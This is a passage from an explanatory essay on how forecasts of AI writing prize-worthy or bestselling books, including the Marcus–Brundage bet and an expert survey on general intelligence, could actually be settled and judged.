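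They do include a forecast about AI doing whole jobs. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Those occupations would include writing and editing. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree, the median expert expected that agreement to come in 2050.

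The experts' shorter-term forecasts already look cautious. In the same survey, they predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had found that a model could do this for tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, one of which is to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" with little or no human involvement. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

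Someone who accepts those terms purely for the money needs to be about 91% sure of winning. In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). That forecast is nearly two years old and comes from only 54 people.

The books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries are far harder than the other tasks. AI has to manage at least one of these three to reach the eight Brundage needs, but he could win even if it failed at both the books and the screenplays. We may not learn anything about novels from the result unless the judges publish a verdict on each task.

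### How anyone would settle these questions

The forecasts look alike, since all of them mention or cover excellent writing, but the evidence that would settle them is quite different.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller, Grace and colleagues | A lab could produce a story good enough for the bestseller list | Nobody named | No limit on human help |
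| Rapid scenario, Murphy and colleagues | The scenario with prize-worthy novels best matches AI as a whole | The panel, in 2030 | As cheap and reliable as a professional |
| Pulitzer-calibre books, Marcus and Brundage | AI can write both fiction and non-fiction of that standard | Agreed judges, after 2027 | Little or no human involvement, at modest cost |
| General intelligence, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all the tasks in their jobs | A majority of the panel | At most five times the human cost |

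Bestseller lists are a less objective test than they seem, because sales depend on fame, publicity and price as well as on the book. Thélyson Orélien's novel topped the French list during a scandal over whether AI had written it, and outsiders don't know how much of it AI wrote. A celebrity's name could put a dull machine-written thriller on the list, while a better one by an unknown might sell 250 copies. Grace and colleagues avoided some of this problem by asking whether a story would be good enough to make the list, but someone then has to judge that without sales figures.

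The bestseller question also didn't limit human help, although the survey specified that the machine must do several other tasks, such as building a payment website, without further human input. A novelist who spent a year fixing a model's draft might satisfy the question, so some respondents may have had this in mind while others imagined a machine working alone.

None of the four questions requires an AI's name on the cover. That requirement would be easy to check, but it would count only people who admit to using AI. It would exclude Hart's 200 novels, however much of them the programs wrote, because she kept quiet about using AI due to the stigma. The question would then measure attribution, which depends on publishers' and readers' attitudes as much as on what models can do.

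Critics would have to judge whether a book is Pulitzer-calibre, and they often disagree. In the imitation experiments, when the models were given only instructions, even expert readers agreed only moderately about which of two short passages was better. Judges may also mark a book down because they know a machine wrote it, so the Marcus and Brundage panel would do better to read the books without knowing who or what wrote them, mixed with real prizewinners that its members haven't read.

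The hardest condition to apply is "little or no human involvement". Marcus and Brundage suggest that a system could use about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's time on a task. Suppose an engineer uses the system to generate a hundred novels and spends those ten weeks reading them to find the best. The engineer hasn't written a sentence, but choosing well can greatly improve the result. If the judges ignore that work, they will credit the system with the engineer's editorial judgement.

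All three forecasts about books therefore mostly measure output quality, with some attention to who produced it. The bet comes closest to testing the practice of writing because it includes non-fiction, and a Pulitzer-calibre work of reporting needs someone to find the story, persuade people to talk and check what they say. Karger and colleagues add negotiating the contract, which is also part of a professional writer's job.

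The forecast about general intelligence covers more of the job, because it counts tasks across a whole occupation. But a system could pass by doing 90% of an editor's tasks very well and failing at the other 10%, which might include deciding that a book isn't worth publishing.

Forecasters could ask more directly about practice, such as whether a national magazine will, by 2030, print a reported feature by an AI agent that was given only a subject and a deadline and answered two rounds of editors' questions without human help. The answer could be checked against the magazine's emails. A question about livelihoods would be simpler, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics already counts writers' jobs and forecasters could predict the figure for 2030. That forecast would be more useful to a copywriter deciding whether to retrain than a predicted date for the first AI bestseller.
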